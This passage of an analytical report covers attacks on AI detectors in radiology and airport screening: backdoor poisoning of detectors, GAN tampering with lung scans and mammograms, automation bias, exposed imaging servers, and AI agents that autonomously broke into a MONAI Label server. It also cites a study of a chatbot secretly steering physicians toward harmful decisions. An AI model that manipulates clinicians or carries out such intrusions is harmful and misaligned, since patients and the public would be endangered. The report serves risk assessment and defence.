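Dorje and colleagues call this result surprising because attackers usually exploit the deep-learning part of a system. The comparison is not entirely fair, because three of the five deep-learning algorithms could process simulated data but not the researchers' real measurements. But the other two showed the same pattern at low power. Even if a scanner uses a robust algorithm to form the image, it could still pass that image to a detector that is easy to fool.

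Dorje and colleagues present the threat as practical, but their experiment only partly supports this. They recorded real signals with two small radar sensors on a laboratory bench and simulated the attacks on a computer. They had no airport scanner, and their own equipment can take hours to record one image. The simulated attacker knows the sensor's position, what it transmits and what it receives at each moment, and can synchronise with it precisely. Dorje and colleagues say that low-cost hardware cannot do this today. An unoptimised random signal at ten times the scanner's power only wiped out the image, and an operator should be suspicious of a blank scan when someone is standing in the machine. The researchers suggest several defences, such as varying the scanner's signal unpredictably and comparing several sensors, but did not test them.

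### Poisoned training data

An attacker who poisons a detector's training scans can give it a backdoor, so that the detector works normally until a particular object, the trigger, appears in the picture. *BadDet+* (2026), a paper on detectors for ordinary camera images, traces backdoors in object detection to work by Chan and colleagues in 2022. In one form of the attack, the detector learns to overlook an object whenever the trigger is present. Later researchers used a T-shirt or a basketball as the trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to edit any images after training.

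A backdoor is in some ways better for a smuggler than X-Adv, because it needs no careful optimisation on the day and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal it. However, the attacker has to tamper with the training data. Manufacturers that collect and label their own scans are less exposed to this than research groups, which rely heavily on a few public datasets, according to Isaac-Medina and colleagues. The trigger would also have to be recognisable in an X-ray, which rules out a printed T-shirt. Moving from digital to physical triggers has been difficult even with cameras. *BadDet+* cites work by Doan and colleagues (2024), who found that backdoors trained with artificial triggers worked poorly on real objects such as traffic signs until the researchers added photographs of physical triggers to the training data. Results from camera images therefore give manufacturers a reason to check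 where their training scans come from, but they don't show how well a backdoor would work in a baggage scanner.

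## Whether people catch the error

Hospitals and most airports rely on a person to catch software errors. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of experiment. Some show people altered images to study content tampering, which deceives the person as well as the software. Others show people genuine images with wrong advice to study machine errors, such as those caused by an invisible perturbation.

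### Cancers added to lung scans, and removed

CT-GAN, the tampering software built by Mirsky and colleagues, uses generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, produces images, and the other learns to tell them from real ones, so the generator has to make increasingly convincing fakes. The researchers cut small cubes containing large nodules out of public lung scans and blanked out the middle of each. The generator learned to fill the gap with a nodule that matched the surrounding tissue. Another pair of networks, trained on cubes with only tiny, harmless nodules, learned to fill the gap with healthy-looking lung.

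Three radiologists with two, five and seven years of experience then read 100 complete CT scans, 70 altered and 30 authentic, spending about ten minutes on each. For the first 80 scans, they did not know the experiment's purpose. A lung cancer screening model that won a major competition in 2017 also analyzed these scans. The table gives the number of patients in each group.

| Reader | Added cancer, diagnosed as cancer (of 30) | Removed cancer, declared healthy (of 30) | Real cancer, found (of 10) | Healthy, declared healthy (of 10) |
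|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist, 2 years | 29 | 28 | 9 | 10 |
| Radiologist, 5 years | 30 | 27 | 10 | 10 |
| Radiologist, 7 years | 30 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| Screening model | 30 | 26 | 10 | 10 |

The last two columns show that the readers were good at the task, so the tampering caused nearly all of their errors. According to the paper's introduction, the radiologists misread 99% of the added cancers and 94% of the removed ones. The results section gives 95.8% for removals, while the patient counts above come to 90%. The paper also describes the screening model as completely fooled, but it still detected cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose cancers the researchers had removed.

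The radiologists agreed that about a third of the added cancers called for immediate surgery or a biopsy, and that all needed some follow-up. The added tumours seemed more malignant to the more experienced radiologists. Only one of the three mentioned anything odd, which was some noise in one scan where a tumour had been.

Before the radiologists read the remaining 20 scans, the researchers told them about the attack and asked them to pick out the fake, real and removed nodules. The radiologists still misjudged 60% of the patients with added cancers and 87% of those with removed ones, according to the paper's introduction, or 70% and 90% according to its results section. The warning helped more against added cancers, probably in part because an added tumour gives a suspicious reader something to examine, whereas a removed one leaves only ordinary-looking lung. One radiologist learned to recognise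 a pattern that revealed several fakes. After the warning, however, the radiologists also declared real findings fake and had little confidence in their judgements.

This part of the experiment is too small to give a reliable rate. The three radiologists each saw only five patients with added cancers and five with removed ones, so 60% and 87% correspond to 9 and 13 readings out of 15. Mirsky and colleagues argue that more radiologists would probably not have changed the results, because the three agreed closely. But the three had at most seven years of experience, so their agreement is weak evidence of how a chest specialist with twenty years would perform.

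A further test suggests that the deception depends on how well the added tissue fits the scan. The researchers used software to paste a real tumour from another patient's scan into each of ten healthy scans. One of the radiologists recognised all ten as fakes, but also rejected three of ten authentic scans. The pasted tumours had visible flaws, such as airways that stopped abruptly and noise that didn't match the rest of the scan.

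None of these trials tested whether comparing a scan with the patient's earlier ones would expose tampering. A large nodule that disappears between scans without treatment should puzzle a radiologist who compares them, unless the attacker has altered both. The comparison is less useful for detecting an added cancer, because real tumours also appear where earlier scans showed nothing, and it is impossible for a patient's first scan.

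Mirsky and colleagues also tested whether an intruder could reach the scans. With a hospital's permission, they entered its radiology department at night and took 30 seconds to install a small device between a CT scanner and the network that carries its images. They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the result, which the system had sent in readable form even over a connection that was supposed to be encrypted. They reported this to the supplier of the hospital's image software, which had more than 2,000 installations. The supplier replied that encrypting this traffic was not common practice.

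The test showed that the route was open at one hospital in about 2019. But the radiologists in the reading trials saw scans altered in the laboratory, so no single experiment has followed a tampered scan from a hospital's network to a diagnosis. Meanwhile, the method of altering scans has become easier to reproduce. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes a set of 8,577 lung CT images in which Zingarini and colleagues added or removed nodules with several kinds of image generator. These images also misled automated diagnosis.

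### Telling altered mammograms from real ones

Zhou and colleagues studied mammograms on a larger scale, with 4,346 images from 1,284 women, 366 of whom had biopsy-confirmed cancer. They trained one generator to insert cancerous tissue into them and another to remove it, then ran the altered test images through the classifier described at the start of this report. The alterations reversed the classifier's answer in 69.1% (251 of 363) of the cases it had originally classified correctly. The answer changed to "no cancer" for 42 of the 44 images with cancer, and to "cancer" for 209 of the 319 images without it.

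On unaltered test images, the classifier found only 59.5% of the real cancers and labeled about 80% of all images "no cancer." This tendency probably helps explain why removals worked so much more often than insertions. The combined figure of 69.1% mostly reflects insertions, because far more of the images were cancer-free. A classifier with a different threshold would give a different percentage, and Zhou and colleagues tested only one.

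By another measure, the attack was more successful than the percentage suggests. When the researchers scored the classifier against the diagnosis each altered image was meant to show, its AUC was 0.94, compared with 0.82 on the real images. To the classifier, the altered images were clearer examples of "cancer" and "no cancer" than the real ones.

The five breast radiologists in the study labeled each image as real, not real, or impossible to tell, but made no diagnoses. After looking at some real images to get used to the reduced resolution, they judged 436 images, half of them altered. They then studied 100 examples on their own, each showing the original, the altered version and the difference between them, and judged 440 new images. The table compares the results before and after this training.

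| Reader's experience | Altered images spotted, before | After | Real images accepted, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training did not improve readers' average accuracy, which stayed at 64%, although Zhou and colleagues conclude that it showed promise. After training, readers spotted 49% of altered images, up from 46%, but accepted 78% of real ones, down from 83%. Only the reader with 12 years of experience clearly improved. The one with 13 years mainly became more suspicious, catching more altered images but also rejecting more real ones, and the least experienced reader got worse at spotting alterations. The training was very simple and did not explain what to look for, so a better course might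 do more. Spending longer on each image did not obviously help either, since the two slowest readers were among the least accurate.

Rejecting real images matters more than the study design suggests, because half of the test images were fakes, whereas in a hospital almost none would be. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, readers who performed as these five did before training would question about 1,700 genuine mammograms and would be slightly more likely to miss the altered one than to catch it. On these figures, no clinic could investigate every false alarm, although Zhou and colleagues regard the extra ones as probably tolerable. In practice, radiologists who know that tampering is rare would surely question fewer images, and so catch fewer fakes.

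Zhou and colleagues point out that in a hospital, a patient's history and earlier images would quickly expose a mammogram replaced with an entirely different one. An alteration limited to one small area is harder to catch this way because the rest of the image still belongs to the patient.

### X-rays of patients who never existed

Image generators that anyone can use now produce whole X-rays from a written request. In a study published in *Radiology* in March 2026, Tordjman and colleagues tested whether radiologists could recognise these fakes. The study involved 17 radiologists from six countries and 264 X-rays, half of them real.

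The radiologists first saw 154 images of various parts of the body, 77 of them made by ChatGPT. Without knowing the purpose of the study, they rated the technical quality of each image and gave a diagnosis. When the researchers then asked whether anything had seemed unusual, 7 of the 17 radiologists (41%) said that some of the images were AI-generated. Blum (2026), in *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists*, reports that 76% of the participants had not known that tools such as ChatGPT could make realistic X-rays, which may explain why so few suspected AI.

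Once the radiologists knew that some images were synthetic, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second set of 110 chest X-rays, with fakes from RoentGen, a specialised generator, accuracy was 70%. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), an announcement from the society that publishes the journal, individual scores on the ChatGPT set ranged from 58% to 92% and were unrelated to years of experience. Specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. The fakes often looked too perfect, with very smooth bones, very straight spines and unusually clean fractures.

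Tordjman told Diagnostic Imaging (2026) that one in five of the AI-generated X-rays went undetected. If this holds for the ChatGPT set, the radiologists caught about 80% of the fakes, and their overall accuracy of 75% means they accepted only about 70% of the real X-rays. As in the mammogram study, the radiologists suspected many real images.

These results do not measure misdiagnosis, because the ChatGPT images did not show real patients whose conditions a radiologist could get wrong. JUCM's *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot* reports that diagnoses were about 92% accurate for both synthetic and real images, so the radiologists usually recognised what the fake X-rays were meant to show. Someone could use such an image, of a broken hand for example, to support a false injury claim. Altering the scan of a patient who is waiting for treatment is a different threat, because the new image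 has to match what is already known about that patient's body.

The two threats may be converging. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, a 2026 reader study, warns that a generator can alter a person's own normal chest X-ray so that it plausibly shows disease. Radiologists detected few such synthetic images when they saw them in isolation.

Other tests of synthetic images have given mixed results. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists can identify three out of four AI-generated images* describes a study by Cronshaw and Williams with a result close to Tordjman's. In *MAM-E*, which presents a mammogram generator, only one radiologist, with 30 years of experience, rated real and synthetic images, and achieved an AUC of 0.49, no better than chance. The readers in Zhou and colleagues' study spotted an average of 46% of the altered mammograms, far below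 the 80% or so that Tordjman's statement implies for wholly synthetic X-rays, even though the mammogram software was about five years older. The image types and readers differ, but the gap is consistent with alterations being harder to notice when most of the picture is real.

### A true picture with wrong advice

When a perturbation is invisible, the screener or doctor can still see the evidence that the software's answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues think an expert would notice the mismatch, which assumes that experts stick to their own reading when the software disagrees.

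Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement, cast doubt on that assumption. In the best-known radiology experiment, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to grade on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly.

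| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the system's suggestions were correct. When they were wrong, even the very experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. The least experienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow the system when it overstated how serious a finding was.

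The fall of about 60 percentage points among inexperienced readers overstates the harm that bad advice does compared with no advice, because the correct suggestions presumably helped them. A wrong grade also does not always lead to a wrong decision. For example, "nothing abnormal" and "benign finding" are separate BI-RADS grades, but both normally lead to routine screening. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review published in 2026, adds that the figures do not carry over directly to practice, because the AI system was simulated and 30% of its suggestions after the first ten were wrong. A real product with that many errors might lose its users' trust, but one that is nearly always right might earn more trust than the simulated system did, which could help an attacker who needs only one wrong answer.

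*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found that false alarms from AI software swayed experienced readers less. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with and once without software that marked possible aneurysms (bulges in an artery). On scans where the software raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

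People sometimes defer less to software than to each other. Many breast screening programmes have two people read every mammogram. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), software replaced the first reader for some cases. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader had about twice the odds of reaching the correct final decision if that opinion came from the software rather than a colleague. Final accuracy was still lower with the software (80.8% versus 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms. The readers also dismissed a few cancers that the software had correctly flagged.

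None of these experiments used perturbed images, but this matters little because the doctor sees an ordinary picture and a wrong suggestion either way. The choice of cases matters more. If an attacker makes the software call an obvious melanoma benign, a dermatologist who looks at the photograph may overrule it. An attacker who alters only borderline cases, as in the insurance scenario discussed earlier, just needs the doctor to accept a suggestion that seems reasonable. The reader studies don't let an attacker choose the cases, so they may underestimate how often a deliberate attack would go unnoticed.

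A chatbot can also argue for its answer. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 225 physicians. They made harmful decisions far more often when an AI assistant was secretly steering them, and clinical experience did not clearly protect them.

### Screeners and their alarms

A checkpoint screener working with automated alarms can err by ignoring a correct alarm or by clearing a bag because no alarm has sounded. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) measured both errors in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*. They tested 100 professional screeners from one international airport on realistic bag scans, some containing simulated bombs, guns or knives. Two groups worked with simulated explosives detection, which drew a red frame around possible bombs.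 One of these groups saw easier images, and the other saw harder, more cluttered ones. A third group worked without alarms.

The simulated system marked 12 of 16 bombs and raised 34 false alarms, so only about one alarm in four was correct. On the easier images, screeners ignored 42% of the correct alarms and missed 60% of the bombs that the system had not marked. On the harder images, they ignored 54% and missed 82%, so they caught about 39% of all the bombs, although the system had marked 75%.

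Ignoring correct alarms is known as the cry-wolf effect. The screeners correctly dismissed about nine in ten false alarms, but they also dismissed many real ones. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020), an earlier experiment with 122 screeners, found that the effect depends on the share of alarms that are correct. When the system raised false alarms on 20% of harmless bags and only three alarms in ten were correct, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult items. At a real checkpoint, bombs are so rare that practically every alarm is false. Airports partly make up for this by inserting images of prohibited items into real scans, which raises the share of bags that appear to contain one to about 2–4%.

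The unmarked bombs are the closer comparison for adversarial attacks that hide a weapon from the software. The 2022 paper attributes the high miss rates to excessive reliance on the machine, but some of the missed bombs may have been ones that hardly anyone would have found unaided. The experiment can't fully separate these explanations because no group saw the harder images without alarms. Screeners did well at finding the guns and knives in the same test, which never triggered a red frame because the system looked only for explosives. This is only partly reassuring, because screeners might well take the absence of an alarm from a knife detector as evidence that a bag contains no knife. They had no reason to draw that conclusion from an explosives detector, and the experiment did not test a knife detector.

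In a later experiment, screeners found bombs the system had missed much more often. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners, whose simulated system again marked 75% of the bombs. The screeners found 90% to 93% of all the bombs, so even if they acted on every correct alarm, they must have found at least 60% of the unmarked ones. The bombs were easier to recognise than those in the 2022 test. Together, the experiments suggest that screeners will act without an alarm when they can recognise what is in the bag, but depend more on the system when the contents are hard to recognise.

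The 2025 experiment was mainly designed to study alarms in the wrong place. The standard version of X-Adv, the attack on baggage detectors, produces high-confidence false boxes that might draw the screener's eye away from the knife. The researchers divided the screeners into three groups. The first group saw false alarms only on harmless bags, the second saw them only on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the bag, and the third saw a mixture.

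Screeners whose false alarms could appear on bags containing weapons had a knife detection rate about 8 percentage points lower than the first group's. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was smaller and less consistent. In the group where all false alarms were misplaced in this way, only half of the knife images had one, so the loss on those images may have been greater than the average loss. The screeners recognised most of the misplaced alarms as errors, so an alarm can do harm by distracting people even when they do not believe it. One explanation Huegli and colleagues offer is that dealing with the alarm leads people to stop searching too early.

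The practical loss could be smaller, though, because the experiment counted a knife as found only if the screener marked the knife itself. A screener who sent the bag for a search because of the false alarm would have been counted as missing the knife, even though the search might have turned it up. However, the experiment probably understated how often screeners would miss items in practice, because almost a quarter of its images contained a prohibited item, and people generally miss more when targets are rarer.

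All of these researchers recommend sending every bag that raises an explosives alarm to a secondary search, whatever the screener thinks of the image. *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (2018) found that screening under this rule caught more explosives than letting screeners dismiss alarms on screen, but led to slightly more unnecessary searches. The rule would also make misplaced alarms less useful to a smuggler, because someone would open the bag anyway.

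Having screeners check alarms does nothing about a weapon that raises no alarm, which is what a smuggler would aim for. Huegli and colleagues therefore insist that screeners should keep inspecting every image, including those the software has passed. That inspection does not happen in the alarm-only arrangement described at the start of this report, where an operator opens an image only after an alarm.

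## Evidence from hospitals and airports in operation

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed that an attacker used an adversarial input or content tampering to change a result in a working hospital or at an airport checkpoint. No such case seems to have reached the courts, regulators' public records or the press. In the closest tests researchers have run on real systems, Mirsky and colleagues intercepted a scan inside a hospital with its permission, and Oda and Takemoto fooled skin cancer apps that anyone can download. There is much more evidence that outsiders can get access to medical images and the systems that hold them.

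### What is known about attacks on hospitals

Even the number of break-ins at radiology departments is unknown. In *Radiology vs. ransomware*, a September 2026 article, Keen quotes Po-Hao Chen, chair of the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), as saying that "no published data exists on successful attacks against hospital radiology departments specifically". Chen added that such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000, but outsiders can't check this without published data.

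According to Keen, at least 289 cybersecurity incidents affected EU healthcare providers in 2024, more than in any other essential sector. The FBI counted 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US healthcare organisations in 2025. These figures show that criminals regularly get into healthcare networks, but not how often they could have changed a scan. Ransomware attackers also announce themselves, whereas someone who alters a diagnosis needs to stay unnoticed.

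One possible exception to the lack of known cases appears in a summary of talks at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, which accompanies Keen's article. The summary mentions "real-world cases" and describes a hidden prompt in an abdominal CT image, but it names no hospital, patient or product, so it isn't enough to confirm an attack. The example may have been a demonstration, since researchers had already published experiments with hidden text in cancer images.

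### From the scanner to the report

A scan passes through the PACS, any diagnostic software and the radiologist on its way from the scanner to the patient's record. Hospitals arrange these steps differently, but the table shows the main places where someone could interfere.

| Place | What an attacker could change | Who would receive the change |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | The image as the scanner creates it | Everyone |
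| Connection from scanner to PACS | The image on its way to storage | Software and radiologist |
| PACS | Stored scans, including earlier ones | Anyone who opens them afterwards |
| Connection from PACS to diagnostic software | The software's copy | Software only |
| Connection back from the software | The score or markings | Radiologist |
| Report or patient record | The written diagnosis | The doctors treating the patient |

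If an attacker slightly perturbed an image on its way from the PACS to the software, the radiologist would still have a clean copy. The hospital could then expose the attack by comparing the two copies, if it had kept the one the software received. A change made before the image reaches the PACS is harder to expose because both copies contain it. The scanner might still hold the original, but Keen reports that most scanners automatically delete images when their storage fills up.

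Someone who can change the software's score doesn't need to fool the model. Adversarial inputs are therefore most useful to people who can alter an image but can't change the software or its output, such as a clinic that sends photographs to an insurer. Images can also reach hospitals from outside on discs and USB drives, and Reza Forghani, a neuroradiologist whom Keen quotes, warns hospitals against loading these without a careful security check.

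The DICOM standard does little to prevent unauthorized access to image servers. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that before exchanging images, a computer requests a connection by sending the server a name for itself and a name for the server. Anyone can make up these names, which are sent unencrypted. The standard also supports passwords and other credentials, but they are optional, and the standard lets servers ignore them.

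Once connected, the computer can send commands to test the connection, search for patients, retrieve images, or save an image on the server. If the server does not restrict the save command, C-STORE, a stranger can add a false image to a patient's record. Yaben and colleagues also describe tampering in which an attacker deletes an existing record and replaces it.

### Imaging servers open to the internet

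In January 2026, Yaben and colleagues scanned the internet for DICOM servers on five commonly used ports (numbered entry points on a computer). They found 6,646 addresses that appeared to host one. Many were probably decoys, which security researchers set up to attract and observe attackers. The team removed 2,625 suspicious addresses, including 1,419 that answered on more than three of the five ports and 1,194 that omitted an identifier required by the DICOM standard.

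Of the remaining 4,021, only 42 refused the connection. The other 3,979 accepted it without encryption or a password. Of these, 1,551 ran software with known flaws that an attacker could exploit remotely.

To protect patients, the researchers stopped after the connection test and did not try to read or save any images. They therefore assumed, without testing it directly, that these servers would also accept a falsified scan. They tested six products from five suppliers in their own laboratory. In the basic installation of each product, any computer that completed the connection could use every command. However, the researchers had turned off the test machine's firewall, and some products restricted which computers could connect.

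The count also includes systems outside hospitals. Yaben and colleagues could link only five addresses to hospitals and several to clinics, although the database they used to identify owners was incomplete. By May, only one of the five hospital servers was still reachable. The exposed servers hold personal data as well as test data. Yaben and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yazdanmehr, who found more than 16 million personal records on 3,806 open servers.

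A separate count gives a similar total but may include more decoys. In *A Hidden Vulnerability in Healthcare*, a security company's study, Huq and Alves used the search engine Shodan to identify 3,627 exposed servers in November and December 2025. They say they filtered out decoys, but 1,175 of the servers gave no software identifier, which Yaben and colleagues treat as a sign of a decoy. Either about a third of Huq and Alves's total is doubtful, or Yaben and colleagues discarded some real servers. Huq and Alves list image manipulation among the possible consequences of exposure but report no case of it.

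Rapid7's *Your MRI is Online*, last updated in March 2026, reports that more than 30 UK systems answered DICOM requests on the most common port.

Telling owners about the problem had little effect. Fewer than 5% of the changes that Yaben and colleagues observed after their warnings made a service meaningfully safer. About half of the services they reached in January were already unreachable by April, before they had contacted anyone, probably in large part because addresses change and some systems are temporary. Most suppliers responded with resistance or scepticism, and some blamed their customers for setting up the software badly.

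To see who tries to use such servers, the researchers ran two decoys for 324 days, each with records of 50 invented patients. They recorded 212 connection tests from 131 addresses, but only three sources went on to search the records. They made 15 searches, each covering every patient. Twelve of these came from a source belonging to an academic institution that says it conducts only harmless scans.

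Nobody tried to download an image, but this is weak evidence that attackers have no interest in them. Shodan had flagged both decoys as fakes, so skilled attackers may have left early. The decoy software also imitates only part of the DICOM protocol, and the published counts cover connection tests, searches and downloads, so they do not show whether anyone would upload a false scan to a real server.

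### The MONAI Label intrusion

In September 2026, attackers took control of a university server running MONAI Label, an open-source program that research teams use to label medical scans and train models on them. Amazon's threat intelligence team discovered the attack because the operator had left their hacking tool's control panel open on the internet, exposing the operator's instructions and the tool's results. Amazon published its findings on 20 November.

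The campaign began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), a summary of those findings. The tool, Cairn, coordinates several AI agents towards a goal written in ordinary language. The operator supplied a list of addresses at East Asian universities and instructed the agents to gain command-line access, and the agents planned their own steps. Amazon has moderate confidence that the operator was linked to China, based on the language of the prompts, the time settings and the choice of targets.

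Most of the attempts failed. *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) describes one that took 148 actions over 16 hours and another that tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords. The MONAI Label server was much easier to break into because it had a flaw, apparently unknown until then, that let an outsider save files in places the program should have blocked. The agents went from exploring the program's interface to writing files on the server in about 11 minutes.

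The agents gained full administrator control in a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). They did not need a stolen password because MONAI Label runs without a login unless its owner turns one on. The operator also gave them a route into a second university network that ran the same software. Greig reports a breach of that network as fact, but Amazon inferred it from the existence of the route and has not confirmed it.

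Neither Bot Mutiny nor Greig mentions any altered or stolen images. The agents' stated goal was to control a computer, and the operator's list consisted of university addresses, so the attack may have reached medical software only because one of those computers ran it. The server was a research system, and neither account connects it to patient care.

The intrusion is still relevant to adversarial attacks because such a server holds models and training scans. An intruder with full control could copy a model and use white-box knowledge of it to design perturbations. That knowledge made attacks far more reliable in the laboratory tests. The intruder could also poison the training data by changing the labels on scans. Either attack would matter to patients only if a hospital later used the model or one closely related to it.

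The response was slower than the attack. The program's maintainers corrected the source code on 19 October, but The Hacker News reported on 21 November that they had still not released a corrected version for users to install. Two days later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Federal agencies had until 26 November to deal with it (Constantin, 2026, *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says*).

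### How airports approve detection software

Airports reveal less than hospitals about the software they use. ECAC's public list shows which detection products have passed its tests, but not which airports have switched them on or whether operators still open every image. No public register appears to include that information.

ECAC approves this software under its Common Testing Methodology for automated prohibited item detection systems. Isaac-Medina and colleagues call the methodology the first international equipment standard for the task, and possibly one of the first internationally recognised performance standards for any object detection software. Test centres in ECAC's member states use it to test the equipment, and national authorities decide whether to approve the equipment for their airports. No public information indicates that the tests include objects optimised to fool the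 software.

Results on public scans suggest that a product could pass a test on ordinary bags and still have serious weaknesses. Isaac-Medina and colleagues tested six detectors on PIDray, a set of 124,486 images from airports, subway stations and railway stations. The detectors' mean average precision (mAP) was 81 to 91 when each bag contained a single prohibited item, but 57 to 77 when someone had deliberately hidden the item among other contents.

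Each detector scored 14 to 27 points lower on the deliberately hidden items. In X-Adv's physical test, a randomly placed adversarial object lowered the mAP by 15 to 20 points. The comparison is rough because the scans and detectors differ, but it suggests that a smuggler might do about as well by packing carefully, which requires no model to practise on, as by using an adversarial object without controlling its position.

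The average can also hide poor results on the most dangerous items. On the bags with a single item, the six detectors had an average precision of 96 to 99 for wrenches but only 9 to 51 for guns. The low gun scores may be partly peculiar to the PIDray images, because the same detectors did better on guns in the hidden set and scored 88 to 91 for firearms on another public dataset. An approval test therefore needs separate results for each kind of weapon, on bags that resemble those at the checkpoint.

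In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) sets the requirements for checkpoint equipment. A government laboratory in New Jersey tests explosives detection equipment against classified federal standards. Outsiders can therefore learn that a machine has passed, but not how many threats it missed or what the laboratory put in the bags.

### Covert tests and projected threats

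In a covert test, inspectors pose as passengers and try to carry prohibited items through a checkpoint. The best-known results were leaked. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover teams from the US Department of Homeland Security had gotten mock explosives or banned weapons past TSA screening in 67 of 70 attempts. In 2017, ABC News reported that screening had failed around 80% of the time in a later round.

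These figures show that determined people could get prohibited items through a checkpoint without adversarial inputs. They do not measure the share of knives or guns that image readers miss. Inspectors carried some items on their bodies, so the failures include those of body scanners and hand searches. The inspectors also knew how checkpoints work and were looking for weaknesses. The tests predate the detection software now on ECAC's list. Without the full results, nobody outside government can separate machine errors from human errors.

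Threat image projection tests screeners during their normal work. The scanner's software inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener marks it, the screener sees a message that the threat was artificial. If not, the system records a miss and notifies the screener. This lets airports measure performance on many more threats than real luggage contains.

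These records are a poor guide to adversarial attacks. The stored pictures show ordinary threats, so a high score does not show that a screener would find a knife beside an object designed to distract the software. Also, if the scanner adds the projected picture after the software analyses the bag, the test measures only the screener. To test the screener and the software together, an airport would have to put real objects through the scanner or insert the threat before the automated analysis.

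Airports and governments generally keep both kinds of result secret because a list of the items that screeners miss would help smugglers. The secrecy also prevents outside researchers from comparing detection rates before and after an airport introduces new software.

### Why few reports are weak evidence of safety

A successful attack looks like an ordinary mistake. Diagnostic software misses some cancers without any attack, so one more missed cancer would attract little attention. To discover an attack, a hospital would first have to learn that the result was wrong, perhaps months later when a tumour had grown. Someone would then have to suspect tampering and find an unaltered copy of the scan. Regulators' databases of medical device problems also rely largely on manufacturers, hospitals and patients to recognise a problem and report it.

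A successful attack at an airport may leave nothing to investigate, because the passenger takes both the knife and the object that hid it through the checkpoint. A failed attack can be just as hard to recognise. If a screener finds the knife, the odd piece of metal beside it looks like clutter, and the incident is recorded as an ordinary discovery.

The absence of public reports can be weak evidence that no attacks have succeeded. Suppose that each successful attack independently has a 1% chance of becoming public. If there had been 20 such attacks, the chance of no public report would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Someone who initially thought that no attacks and 20 attacks were equally likely should, after hearing of none, raise the probability of no attacks from 50% to only about 55%. But with 300 attacks, the chance of no report would fall to about 5%.

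The 1% is invented, and the true figure could be higher or lower. But with any such figure, the lack of reports is stronger evidence against frequent attacks than against rare ones. It also does not show how well a system would withstand an attack, because perhaps nobody has tried. Criminals have had access to many hospital networks for years and have found extortion and data theft easier, while smugglers can hide a weapon in a crowded bag. These simpler options may explain the absence of known cases better than the strength of the software does.

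## What the errors cost and who could gain

A follow-up check usually exposes a false alarm, but a miss usually gets no such check. If software wrongly flags a bag, someone searches it and finds nothing. If it wrongly reports a cancer, a biopsy (a tissue sample) normally shows that there is none. But if it clears a bag with a gun inside, the passenger boards with the gun, and if it clears a mammogram with a tumour, the patient goes home untreated. One miss can therefore do far more harm than one false alarm, although false alarms can be so numerous that their total harm matters too.

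### Weapons, searches and evacuations

The TSA told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that it screened 906.7 million passengers, 2.1 billion carry-on bags and 480 million checked bags in 2025. Its busiest day ever was 30 November 2025, when it screened 3,134,613 passengers, according to Newsroom America's *TSA Screens Record 17.8 Million Thanksgiving Travelers* (2026).

Weapons are rare in carry-on bags. TSA (2025) reported 6,678 firearms intercepted at checkpoints in 2024, about 94% of them loaded. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution gives the rate as 7.4 per million people. Dividing the 2025 bag count by the 2024 firearm total gives roughly one gun for every 300,000 carry-on bags. These figures include only the guns that officers found, so they don't show how many got through.

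Most of the guns that got through probably did no harm. The TSA's security director in Atlanta told the newspaper that the vast majority of passengers caught with a gun say they forgot it was there. They have an obvious reason to say so, but with thousands of guns a year and very few attacks on aircraft, most are probably telling the truth. Someone who shapes an object to hide a weapon from a detector is carrying it deliberately, so the average harm from ordinary misses is a poor guide to the harm from an adversarial one. A bomb threatens everyone on board, while a knife threatens only the people within reach. An attack can also kill more people than are on board. The attacks of September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, as Newsroom America noted on their 25th anniversary.

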